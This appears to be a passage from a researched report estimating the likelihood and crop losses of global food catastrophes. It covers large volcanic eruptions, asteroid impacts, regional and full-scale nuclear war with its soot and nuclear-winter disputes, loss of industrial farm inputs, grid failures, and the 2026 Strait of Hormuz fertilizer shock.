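Scientists can list asteroids and calculate their orbits, but they have no comparable list of volcanoes and no similar way to calculate when one will erupt. For many past eruptions, they do not know which volcano was responsible. The source of the 1458 eruption, one of the three largest of the past thousand years, is still unconfirmed. Instruments on a volcano can give days to months of warning, but many dangerous volcanoes have few instruments or none. In Gammon (2022), *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*, Cassidy says that pandemics get $10 billion a year in funding while "volcanoes get next to nothing".

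### Mismatched sizes

Writers on these risks often combine the frequency of a small event with the damage from a large one. The 1 in 6 chance per century is for eruptions at least as strong as Tambora. A super-eruption like Taupo has a chance of about 0.7 percent per century, so pairing the 1 in 6 figure with the effects of a super-eruption overstates the risk more than twentyfold. Similarly, pairing the impact rate for 140-metre asteroids with the damage from a one-kilometre asteroid overstates the risk by a factor of 25 to 50.

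In a University of Birmingham statement, Mani says a giant volcanic eruption is hundreds of times more likely than the impact of an asteroid a kilometre wide. The two events differ in severity, since the asteroid would cool the planet by more than 4 °C and an eruption the size of Tambora's by about 1 °C or less. Eruptions are still hundreds of times more likely when the comparison is between events that would each cut world crop production by 5 percent. The rates are then about once in 1,000 years for eruptions and once in 330,000 years for asteroid impacts on land.

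### The estimates for the comparison

An eruption would have to be roughly the size of Tambora to cut global food production by 5 percent. If a repeat of Tambora would cut production by 5 percent, the chance of such a loss is 0.16 percent a year. If it would cut production by only about 3.5 percent, a 5 percent loss would take an eruption with about one and a half times Tambora's effect on sunlight. Lin and colleagues count 25 of those, which is 0.06 percent a year. A middle value of 0.1 percent happens to match the older figure, but that figure was the chance of an eruption, not of a 5 percent loss.

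| Measure | Volcanic eruptions |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 0.1% (plausible range 0.03 to 0.25%) |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | 5 to 12% |
| Duration | One to three years |
| Strength of the evidence | Moderate for how often eruptions happen, weak for the crop loss, since none this large has struck modern farming |

| Measure | Asteroid impacts |
|---|---|
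| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 0.0001% (plausible range 0.00001 to 0.0005%) |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | 5 to 25% for asteroids of 370 to 740 metres, more for larger ones |
| Duration | Two to four years |
| Strength of the evidence | Strong that the chance is very small, weak for the crop loss, which rests mainly on one climate model |

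## Nuclear war

Smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight and cool the land much as a large volcanic eruption does, but for longer. Soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises, so it can stay in the stratosphere for years after volcanic droplets would have fallen out. In the best-known simulations, world crop calories fall by 7 percent after a small regional war and by about 90 percent after an all-out war between the United States and Russia. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and after a regional war that amount would determine whether there was a world food shortage at all.

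### From bombs to soot

In 2021 the US Congress commissioned a review of this research. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) breaks the problem into a sequence of causes, with uncertainty growing at each step.

1. **Weapons hit cities.** Missile silos and airfields contain little to burn, so the number of weapons that hit cities matters most. The committee proposed four wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It expects countries at war to use about half of their arsenals, while some earlier studies assumed they would use everything.
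2. **The cities burn.** The heat flash and broken gas lines start many fires at once. These can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides and burns nearly everything beneath it. Hiroshima had one. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter as much ground, probably because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn.
3. **The fuel turns into soot.** The amount depends on what the buildings are made of and how much air the fire gets.
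4. **The soot rises above the rain.** Rain soon washes out the rest, as it does volcanic ash.
5. **The soot stays up.** Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated that it would take 8.7 years for the amount in the stratosphere to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. Earlier studies had put this at 4 to 6.5 years.
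6. **The land cools and harvests shrink.**

The first four links make up a multiplication:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per square metre × share burned × soot per tonne of fuel × share lifted.

Robock, Toon and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, introduced the standard regional case, in which India and Pakistan drop 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities. In later studies this war puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The fire at Hiroshima covered about 11.65 square kilometres, so 100 such fires would burn 1,165. Hiroshima had roughly 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The first nuclear winter study, from 1983, implies that about 1 percent of burned fuel becomes soot. On those figures, the fires would produce

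1,165 million m² × 40 kg × 1% = 0.47 million tonnes,

less than a tenth of the standard figure.

Most of the gap comes from the fuel estimates. Toon's group estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person. A district with 30,000 people per square kilometre would then have 330 kilograms per square metre, and the same calculation gives 3.8 million tonnes of soot. Evidence for the 11 tonnes is mixed. The National Academies cite a study of Washington, D.C., in which fuel per person ranged from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes depending on land use, and a survey of homes in Kanpur, India, that found 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. If five-storey blocks of such homes covered half the ground, they would hold about 75 kilograms per square metre of land. Vehicles, warehouses and fuel depots would add to this, but they would have to hold three times as much fuel as the homes to bring the total to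 330.

Whether a firestorm forms also depends on fuel. By the usual rule of thumb, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a fire larger than 1.3 square kilometres. Estimates for whole American cities are only 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, though city centres have far more. Most climate studies assume that every bomb starts a firestorm, without checking these conditions.

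### The dispute over how high the soot would go

Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the same war between India and Pakistan in more detail. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* models the fireball, the spread of the fire, the rising smoke and the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon washed it out. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and any significant cooling ended within five years and was mostly in the far north.

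The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at 9 to 13 kilometres, and got about as much cooling as the earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree on how soot at that height affects the climate, but disagree on how much soot the fires would send there.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated a lightly built suburb with too little fuel for a firestorm, and had left moisture out of the rising plume. Moisture matters because water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which can raise a plume by several kilometres, according to the National Academies. Reisner's team published a rebuttal defending its result.

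A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, tested how the climate effect depends on the amount of fuel burned. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found that with 10 kilograms per square metre, the soot had no effect on world climate. Los Alamos had assumed about that much, reasoning that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete. With 160 kilograms, close to estimates for Hamburg in 1943, the soot reached the stratosphere. The planet then cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C, according to ZME Science. The dimming lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Hiroshima's 40 kilograms lies between the two cases, so the experiment does not settle which is closer to a real war.

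The wildfires that burned in Australia in 2019 and 2020 offer a partial test of how well smoke rises. The Academies' committee estimated from satellite data that the fires released 7.5 million tonnes of particles and that roughly a quarter of them reached the stratosphere. The margin of error is as large as the estimate. Some of the smoke then climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020 as sunlight heated it, which confirms that solar heating can lift smoke. But only about 2.5 percent of that smoke was black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight best. Some nuclear war simulations assume pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

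The committee did not say which group was right. It ran no simulations, and it called for a series of projects in which different teams model the same war. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also urged researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and focus less on the extremes. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

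*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) attributes the disagreement over cooling to who employs the scientists. University scientists have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a military strategy that severe cooling would undermine, since a country that struck first would also starve itself. Employers may well affect which assumptions seem natural, but the Livermore result does not fit the pattern neatly, because scientists at that weapons laboratory found substantial cooling once they assumed enough fuel. Measuring the fuel in South Asian cities would do more to resolve the dispute than examining scientists' motives.

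### What each amount of soot would do to food

In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the most complete estimate of food losses from nuclear war. They used a climate model to simulate soot entering the atmosphere in mid-May, then fed the resulting weather into a model of maize, rice, soya beans and spring wheat and a model of ocean fishing. They assumed that all other crops would change by the average of those four. In the table, food means calories available to people worldwide in the second year, compared with 2010.

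| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Food if farmers keep feeding livestock as before | Food if people eat half the feed grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, India and Pakistan | −8% | +14% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons, India and Pakistan | −24% | −6% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons, India and Pakistan | −33% | −17% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons, India and Pakistan | −42% | −28% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons, India and Pakistan | −49% | −37% |
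| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons, United States and allies against Russia | −81% | −77% |

Crop production, the better measure for comparing disasters, would fall by an average of 7 percent over the first five years after the smallest war and by up to 50 percent after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot. After the largest war, it would be down by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Eating feed grain would more than replace the calories lost in the smallest war if countries shared food, but it would hardly help after the largest because the feed crops would fail too.

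The estimate for the smallest case may be too low. On average, six other crop models projected larger food losses from the same amount of soot, and the simulation that Cassidy and Mani used as a stand-in for a volcanic eruption projected an 11 percent loss. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports that the cold would shorten the growing season by up to 20 days in much of the northern hemisphere in the first year. Maize in many northern fields ripens less than 20 days before the frost.

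Cooling over farmland peaks within two years, at 1.5 °C in the smallest war and 14.8 °C in the largest. With 27 million tonnes of soot, harvests in the northern middle and high latitudes fall by more than half, while India and Pakistan lose less than 10 percent to the cold. A war in South Asia would therefore damage harvests most in countries such as Russia and China. Australian wheat does about as well as usual or better, even after the largest war.

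### Assumptions about farming

Several assumptions in the 2022 study make the loss look too small. The crop model leaves out sudden killing frosts and assumes that irrigated fields always get enough water. The study also assumes that fertilizer and fuel remain available, though a war could cut off both, and that the winter wheat harvest changes by the same percentage as the spring wheat harvest, although winter wheat would grow through colder months.

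The crop model also leaves out ultraviolet light. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, and Mills and colleagues calculated that even the 5-million-tonne war would thin the ozone layer by 20 to 50 percent over populated areas. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) explains that the extra ultraviolet would arrive as the soot cleared, when farmers would otherwise expect harvests to recover. Few researchers have studied its effect on crops.

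Other assumptions make the loss look too large. Farmers in the simulation keep planting the same crops and varieties on the same fields. They do not build greenhouses, and nobody produces food that needs little light, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria.

In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State simulated growing maize at 38,572 locations and switching to faster-ripening varieties as the climate cooled. According to ScienceBlog, annual maize production still fell by 7 percent with 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80 percent with 150 million. Ultraviolet light could reduce production by another 7 percent. Yields needed 7 to 12 years to recover.

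Changing which crops grow where may help more. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Doubling a harvest that has fallen by 90 percent would feed twice as many people but still leave an 80 percent loss. Relocation would require farmers in dozens of countries to get the right seed within a year of a nuclear war.

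### Growing wheat in the dark

Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) were the first to test a crop model against real plants grown in the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, they grew wheat, canola and potatoes in growth chambers set to those conditions.

One chamber copied the conditions of a tropical site, at 18 to 20 °C and with about a tenth of the light of a clear summer noon. Wheat, canola and potatoes all produced a usable harvest. Wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the world average, whether or not the plants were short of water. Canola and potato yields were close to normal, but each came from a single pot.

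Another growth chamber simulated conditions at a temperate site. The wheat fell over because its stems were too weak. The team recovered between 0.6 and 2.8 tonnes of grain per hectare by cutting the plants by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. Low light was probably the cause, since wheat in a brighter control chamber stayed upright. Canola stayed upright in both chambers.

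The crop models behind the nuclear winter estimates do not include stems collapsing in the dark, so they may overestimate wheat harvests in Europe, Russia and North America. This hardly changes the total for the largest war, because the models already project that those regions would lose nearly all of their harvest. It would matter more for mid-sized wars, where the models still project a partial northern harvest, but the experiment tested only extreme dimming.

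The tropical result is more encouraging. It supports the idea that farmers near the equator could keep growing wheat and potatoes through a severe nuclear winter, which plans to move crops depend on. The evidence is thin because it includes only six pots of wheat, and plants in a chamber face no storms, pests or late fertilizer deliveries.

### How likely a war is

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test, but that record rules out only rates above about 5 percent a year. Researchers use three other kinds of evidence to estimate the risk.

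A **fault tree** breaks a disaster into the events that must all happen before it. Barrett and colleagues used one in 2013 to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. In simplified form,

chance per year = serious false alarms per year × share of time in a crisis × chance that leaders launch.

If there is one serious false alarm every two years, a crisis 4 percent of the time and a 1 in 10 chance that leaders would launch, the risk of accidental nuclear war is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result is close to what Barrett and colleagues found. The method makes each assumption visible and shows that keeping false alarms rare during a crisis would directly reduce the risk. Its weak point is the chance of launch, which nobody can observe. It also covers only accidental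 war, so the total risk should be higher.

**Counting near misses** replaces several unknown factors with one. Four of the best-known incidents are the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a training tape that American officers briefly took for a Soviet attack in 1979, a Soviet satellite's false report of missile launches in 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian forces in 1995. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in war, the annual risk was

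(4 / 77) × (1 / 20) = 0.26%.

If an incident had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to nuclear war, the estimated probability of war was 0.05 percent, and if the chance was 1 in 5, it was 1 percent. Governments keep many incidents secret, which would make the count too low. But an incident can become famous because it sounds frightening, even if several people would have had to make mistakes before anyone fired.

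Expert forecasts tend to be lower. In a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median nuclear specialist gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.1 percent a year. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 4 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. The chance of any nuclear war is higher, because these forecasts cover only very deadly ones. The forecasts that Wescombe and colleagues report also come to at least 0.1 percent a year.

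Earlier papers on food catastrophes used higher figures. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on eating tree leaves in an emergency, cites two quantitative models that put the probability of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year. Denkenberger and Pearce (2017), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food in the United States*, use about 0.3 percent. They give such a war a 20 percent chance of causing mass starvation in the United States through smoke blocking the sun, for an annual risk of 0.06 percent.

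These estimates are mostly for war between the United States and Russia, and there is less evidence on regional wars. India and Pakistan have both had tested nuclear weapons since 1998, and in those 28 years they have had about five crises that led to fighting or a large mobilisation. If one such crisis in 100 led to nuclear strikes on cities, which is a guess, the chance would be (5 / 28) × (1 / 100), or about 0.18 percent a year.

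### How much depends on the soot

The studies that find severe cooling assume that about 80 percent of the soot from the fires reaches the upper air. The Australian fires suggest closer to a quarter, and the Los Alamos simulations suggest a small fraction, taken here as 5 percent. The table applies each figure to two wars. The regional war is the standard scenario of 100 small weapons. The full-scale war involves 2,000 warheads, the Academies' figure. Half of them are assumed to hit cities, each producing as much soot as in the 150-million-tonne case. Crop losses come from the simulations by Xia and colleagues. Below 5 million tonnes of soot, the losses are scaled in proportion to the soot.

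| Share of soot reaching the stratosphere | Regional war: soot aloft and crop loss | Full-scale war: soot aloft and crop loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 million tonnes, 7% | 34 million tonnes, about 40% |
| 28% | 1.8 million tonnes, 2 to 3% | 12 million tonnes, about 18% |
| 5% | 0.3 million tonnes, under 1% | 2 million tonnes, about 3% |

A 5 percent loss takes about 3.6 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. More than half of the soot from the standard regional war would have to reach the stratosphere to cause that loss, compared with about 8 percent of the soot from the full-scale war. These figures assume that losses are proportional to soot, which probably understates the smaller losses somewhat, because each extra tonne of soot, like sulphur, has less effect than the one before.

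Even without cooling, a full-scale war would cut harvests through lost fuel, fertilizer, transport and farm workers. The American drought of 1988 was enough by itself to push the world's loss past 5 percent, and a thousand warheads on cities, many of them American, would probably do at least that much damage. The soot dispute therefore has little effect on whether a full-scale war would cross the threshold, but a great effect on whether the world would lose a tenth of its food or most of it.

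### The estimates for the comparison

If one regional war in four struck enough cities, and lifted enough soot, to cut world production by more than 5 percent, the annual chance of such a loss would be 0.18 percent divided by four, or about 0.05 percent. An annual chance of 0.2 percent for a full-scale war lies between the forecasters' figures and those of the older models, and nearly every such war would cross the 5 percent threshold.

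| Measure | Regional nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 0.05% (plausible range 0.005 to 0.3%) |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | 5 to 11% with 100 small weapons, up to 50% with 500 larger ones, under 3% if little soot rises |
| Duration | Four to ten years |
| Strength of the evidence | Moderate for the crop loss from a given amount of soot, weak for the soot and for the likelihood |

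| Measure | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing more than 5% | About 0.2% (plausible range 0.05 to 1%) |
| Share of production lost in the worst year | 20 to 40% with 1,000 city strikes, about 90% with 4,400, perhaps 5 to 10% if little soot rises |
| Duration | Five to twelve years |
| Strength of the evidence | Strong that the loss would exceed 5%, weak for its size and for the likelihood |

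## Failures of electricity, fertilizer supply and trade

Harvests can also collapse in normal weather if farmers lose the fertilizer, fuel and electricity that modern farming depends on. The main study of a worldwide loss of electricity and industry estimates that yields of the four biggest crops would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year and by 35 to 48 percent once stored supplies ran out. No disruption close to that scale has ever happened. A much smaller one occurred in 2026, when fighting cut off a large part of the world's fertilizer exports and then most Black Sea grain shipments. It shows how well the food system can absorb the failure of a single part.

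### What a modern yield depends on

Nitrogen matters most for cereals. A wheat crop yielding 8 tonnes per hectare removes about 160 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in its grain, several times what most soils release in a season. Factories make nitrogen fertilizer by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to form ammonia, and turn much of the ammonia into urea, a solid that is easy to ship. Soya beans need little nitrogen fertilizer because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air. Phosphate, the other main fertilizer, lasts longer in the soil, so farmers can often go a season without applying it.

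Tractors, combine harvesters and grain dryers run on fuel. A combine cuts in an hour what one person with a sickle would cut in about a month. Without pesticides and other controls, wheat farmers would lose at least twice as much of their crop to pests as they do now. Electric or diesel pumps supply water to many irrigated fields. Irrigated land is about 20 percent of the world's farmland but grows 40 percent of its food, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023).

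The first kilogram of nitrogen on a field adds far more grain than the last. Suppose a wheat field would lose 45 percent of its yield with no nitrogen at all, which is the figure Moersdorf's team found, and that the farmer now applies just enough to reach the highest yield. A simple curve for the loss from cutting nitrogen by a fraction *c* is then

loss = 45% × *c*².

Cutting fertilizer use by 10 percent reduces the harvest by less than half a percent, a 50 percent cut reduces it by 11 percent, and an 88 percent cut reduces it by 35 percent. These figures come from a curve that is only illustrative and does not suit much of Africa, where farmers apply so little fertilizer that even a small cut would noticeably reduce yields.

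### The simulation of a worldwide loss of industry

Moersdorf and colleagues, most of them members of ALLFED, estimated the effect of losing industrial inputs by comparing places that use a lot of them with places that use few.

1. **Map yields and inputs.** They divided farmland into cells about nine kilometres across. For wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, they recorded each cell's yield around 2010, its nitrogen from fertilizer and manure, its pesticides, the share of its land under irrigation, and whether farmers used machines. They had no world map of farm machinery, so they inferred it from how farmers tilled the soil.
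2. **Fit a formula.** They fitted ln(expected yield) to a weighted sum of those inputs plus classes of temperature, moisture and soil. They used 80 percent of the cells for the fit and tested it on the rest.
3. **Take the inputs away.** In the first year, powered irrigation stops, nitrogen fertilizer falls to about 12 percent of normal use and pesticides to about 10 percent, but machines keep running on stored fuel. From the second year there is no fuel, fertilizer or pesticide. The only added nitrogen is manure from draft cattle, at one animal for every five hectares.
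4. **Compare the predicted yields with real ones.** Where the formula predicted a higher yield than today's, they counted no change.

Because the formula uses logarithms, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cuts a field's yield by 20 percent and losing nitrogen cuts it by 30 percent, the field keeps 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, of its yield.

| Crop | Share of world crop calories | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
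|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 27.5% | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 17.5% | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 12% | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 9% | 15% | 42% |
| **Average of the four** | **66% in total** | **30%** | **45%** |

Even if all other crops did as well as before, the world would lose 20 percent of its crop calories in the first year and 30 percent later. If they did as badly as these four, it would lose 30 percent in the first year and 45 percent later.

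The regions that export the most grain lose the most. Yields in North America and Oceania fall by about 30 percent in the first period and 48 percent in the second, and in parts of central Europe the loss reaches 75 percent. Africa loses about 26 percent, with little difference between the two periods, because many of its farmers already use few bought inputs.

### Why places are a poor guide to a sudden loss

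The formula probably understates the damage, at least for a few years, because it assumes that an Iowa farm that loses its tractor would become like a Malawian maize farm that works without one. The Malawian farmer has hoes, neighbours who know the work, and seed that does tolerably well in poor soil, all of which the Iowa farmer lacks. The second-year scenario assumes enough cattle to work the land. At one animal per five hectares, the roughly 725 million hectares under the four crops would need 145 million draft cattle, a tenth of the world's herd, and hardly any cattle in the main exporting countries have ever pulled a plough.

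A collapse of industry would probably stop seed companies too. Most maize farmers in rich countries buy new hybrid seed every year because saved hybrid seed yields less. Moersdorf and colleagues left seed out of their estimate for lack of data and expect the true loss to be larger. An earlier study, which assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, put the fall at 60 percent.

Other errors can make the estimated losses too large. Places that use little fertilizer often also have poor soil, bad roads and no credit, and a statistical comparison can attribute all of their low yields to the lack of fertilizer. Soils that have been fertilized for decades would also keep supplying some nutrients for a season or two after fertilizer ran out.

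The formula has the wrong shape for partial cuts in nitrogen. It makes the logarithm of yield rise in a straight line with nitrogen, so each extra kilogram adds more grain than the one before, whereas in fields each adds less. Halving the nitrogen on the wheat field above would reduce the yield by 26 percent according to this formula and by 11 percent according to the curve with diminishing returns. For an 88 percent cut the two estimates are much closer, at 41 and 35 percent, so the study is more reliable for a near-total loss of nitrogen than for a shortage.

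The results for rice are the least reliable. The formula predicts that rice yields rise by more than 10 percent when farmers stop using pesticides, which is hard to believe. Moersdorf's team suspects that the maps of rice yields and pesticide use do not line up. The paper also gives two figures for nitrogen's effect on rice, 45 percent in one sentence and 18 percent in another.

The first-year estimate also depends on diesel. The team counts 147 million tonnes in storage, compared with the 111 million tonnes of oil products that farms use each year, and sets petrol aside for transport. But most lorries also run on diesel, and many filling stations need electricity to pump it. If farmers got half the diesel, it would last about eight months, which in many places would cover sowing but not harvest.

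North Korea is the closest real-world test of the simulation. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the country lost most of its cheap oil and much of its fertilizer, and by the mid-1990s its grain harvest had fallen by about half. Floods in 1995 and 1996 caused part of the decline, and the official figures are unreliable, but the decline is consistent with the simulation.

### What could cut the power for a growing season

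A blackout of a few days would hardly affect a harvest. To remove 5 percent of the world's crop calories, an outage would have to last for most of a growing season in several large producers, or for more than a year in a single very large one. The United States grew around 20 percent of those calories in 1988, but its present shares of maize, soya beans, wheat and rice imply only about 13 percent now. A first-year loss of 30 percent there would remove about 4 percent of the world's crop calories, which is not enough by itself. A loss of 48 percent, once stocks had run out, would be enough:

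0.13 × 48% = 6%.

Both figures assume no help from abroad. If only one country lost power, it could import fuel, fertilizer and generators, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

**Solar storms.** The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas that reaches the Earth in one to three days. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat large transformers, which manufacturers build to order in 12 to 24 months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. A storm in March 1989 shut down Quebec's grid and left six million people without power. Most had it back within about nine hours because the grid shut down before the storm could destroy much equipment.

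The strongest geomagnetic storm on record is the Carrington event of 1859. One such storm in 167 years is a rate of 0.6 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from once in 30 years to once in 6,700 years. In 2012 Pete Riley estimated the chance at about 12 percent per decade, or 1.3 percent a year. In 2019 David Moriña and colleagues estimated it at 0.5 to 1.9 percent per decade, or 0.05 to 0.19 percent a year. Both studies extrapolated from smaller storms and differ mainly in how they modelled the rare large ones. In July 2012 a cloud of solar plasma of comparable strength crossed the Earth's orbit about a week after the planet had passed that point.

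These are the odds of the storm itself. The odds that it causes a season without power must be much lower, because grid operators would have at least several hours' warning and geomagnetic storms usually do the most harm at high latitudes. Moersdorf and colleagues note that only a storm of very high magnitude would affect the whole world.

A nuclear warhead that explodes above the atmosphere harms nobody directly, but its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the air below, and these produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A single warhead could affect the whole contiguous United States, but how badly is disputed. A commission set up by the US Congress warned in 2008 of outages lasting many months, while the Electric Power Research Institute,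 which the power industry funds, concluded in 2019 that one detonation would cause regional blackouts but not a long national one.

Such an attack would most likely be part of a full-scale nuclear war, a risk already counted in the previous section, so only the risk of an isolated detonation, for example by a country with few warheads, needs to be added here.

**Cyberattacks.** In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within hours by sending crews to close the switches by hand. An attack that stopped farming would have to hit many grids at once and destroy equipment, or recur faster than engineers could repair the damage. There is no published estimate of how often such an attack might occur, and past attacks are a poor guide because attackers' tools keep improving.

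In a pandemic, power plants and grids would fail from lack of maintenance if workers were too frightened to go to work. Moersdorf and colleagues think this would take a disease considerably deadlier than COVID-19, during which some grid operators had control-room staff live on site. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the annual probability of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza is 0.3 to 1.9 percent. The 1918 pandemic did not stop essential industries for long, so a pandemic severe enough to do so is much rarer.

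### Food that exists but does not arrive

If all international cereal shipments stopped, about 17 percent of the harvest would not reach its buyers. This could cause hunger, but it would not reduce global production in the first year, so it would add nothing to the scenario's severity when that is measured by lost production. The trade collapse would lower the next harvest in countries that import their fertilizer and fuel.

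Economists and network scientists model how a shortage spreads through trade. Zhu, Rulli and Zhou (2026), in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants*, used 2023 data on the production, stocks and trade of wheat, rice, maize and soya beans. If a country in their model falls 100 units short and can release 40 from its stocks, its people cover a tenth of the remaining 60 by eating less. To cover the other 54, the country cuts its exports and buys more, but only from countries that are not yet short. Its trading partners now have less, so the calculation repeats for them until the changes die out.

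The countries that lose most when a big producer fails are small and import most of their food. Bahrain, Fiji, the Maldives, the Comoros and the Solomon Islands rank worst. North Korea ranks best, followed by Chad and Eritrea, because they trade so little that a foreign crop failure barely affects them. Many people in all three go hungry in ordinary years, but the ranking measures only exposure to other countries' bad harvests. The model also leaves out prices and incomes, so Bahrain ranks near Somalia even though it could outbid most other buyers and Somalia could not. When Zhu and colleagues modeled larger reserves or different suppliers for import-dependent countries, overall supply security improved only slightly.

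Their largest shock was 1 percent of world production. A 2025 study led by Jehn examined much larger ones. With the crop losses from 37 million tonnes of soot, as after a large war between India and Pakistan, most countries lost 50 to 100 percent of their imports of the main staples. With a loss of industry that cut world yields by the same amount, most lost 25 to 50 percent. Cold destroys harvests in the northern exporting countries first, while a loss of industry spreads the damage more evenly. Two disasters that cut world production equally can therefore have very different effects on a country that depends on imports.

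### The fertilizer shock of 2026

The American and Israeli war with Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, at the end of February 2026. The Middle East supplies about a third of the world's urea exports according to the International Food Policy Research Institute, and nearly a quarter according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026). Iran stopped making ammonia. Qatar stopped making urea, ammonia and sulphur after damage to its plants, and India cut production because less gas was arriving by ship.

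Urea passed $850 a tonne in April, 80 percent above its February price. World fertilizer trade fell from 58 million tonnes in the first four months of 2025 to 41 million in the same months of 2026, according to FAO figures in Dawn's *Global fertiliser trade down 30pc this year amid Mideast war* (2026).

Fertilizer prices then fell faster than most forecasters expected. In April, the World Bank had predicted that fertilizer would cost over 30 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. By October, it had cut that forecast to 14 percent in *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026), after a third-quarter fall erased the spring surge. India received offers of urea at $352 a tonne that month, according to the International Fertilizer Development Center's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026). Yet Middle Eastern fertilizer exports were still down by 70 percent at the end of October,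 according to Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026). Prices fell largely because China allowed urea exports again, and also because demand weakened once northern farmers had finished their spring spreading.

Phosphate has not recovered as well. Producers need sulphur to make the sulphuric acid used in phosphate fertilizer, and they still cannot get enough at a price they can afford. Brazilian farmers have switched to a cheaper phosphate fertilizer, and imports of it reached a record of nearly 1.7 million tonnes by September.

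US farmers planted more maize than predicted. Before the war, the US agriculture department expected them to sow 94 million acres, according to Biofuels Digest's *USDA shaves corn acres and yield* (2026). In March, analysts in Farm Policy News' *U.S. Corn Acres to Fall in 2026, Surveys Show* (2026) expected the war to push farmers out of maize and into soya beans, which need less fertilizer. Farmers instead planted 96.7 million acres of maize, and a record area of maize and soya beans combined, according to Farm Policy News. Many northern growers had bought their fertilizer before the strait closed, so these plantings are weak evidence of what they would do after a full year of high prices.

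The effect on output looks small. IFPRI estimated by about early summer that 3.9 million tonnes of urea exports had stopped. Urea is 46 percent nitrogen, so that is 1.8 million tonnes of nitrogen in roughly three months. At that rate, and if nobody had replaced any of it, the loss over a year would have been about 7 million tonnes, or 6 percent of the nitrogen that farmers apply. How much grain that costs depends on who goes without:

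- If every farmer used 6 percent less, the curve above gives a loss of 0.45 × 0.06², or under 0.2 percent.
- If 6 percent of fields got none, the loss would be 0.06 × 45 percent, or 2.7 percent.

Real shortages fall between the two, because poor farmers drop out of the market first. The world's cereal harvest fell 1.7 percent from its 2025 record, for several reasons, and FAO raised its forecast for the harvest between June and December. Any larger effect would come in 2027, since fertilizer was least affordable between April and June, according to FAO, and costs remain high enough to discourage planting for next year.

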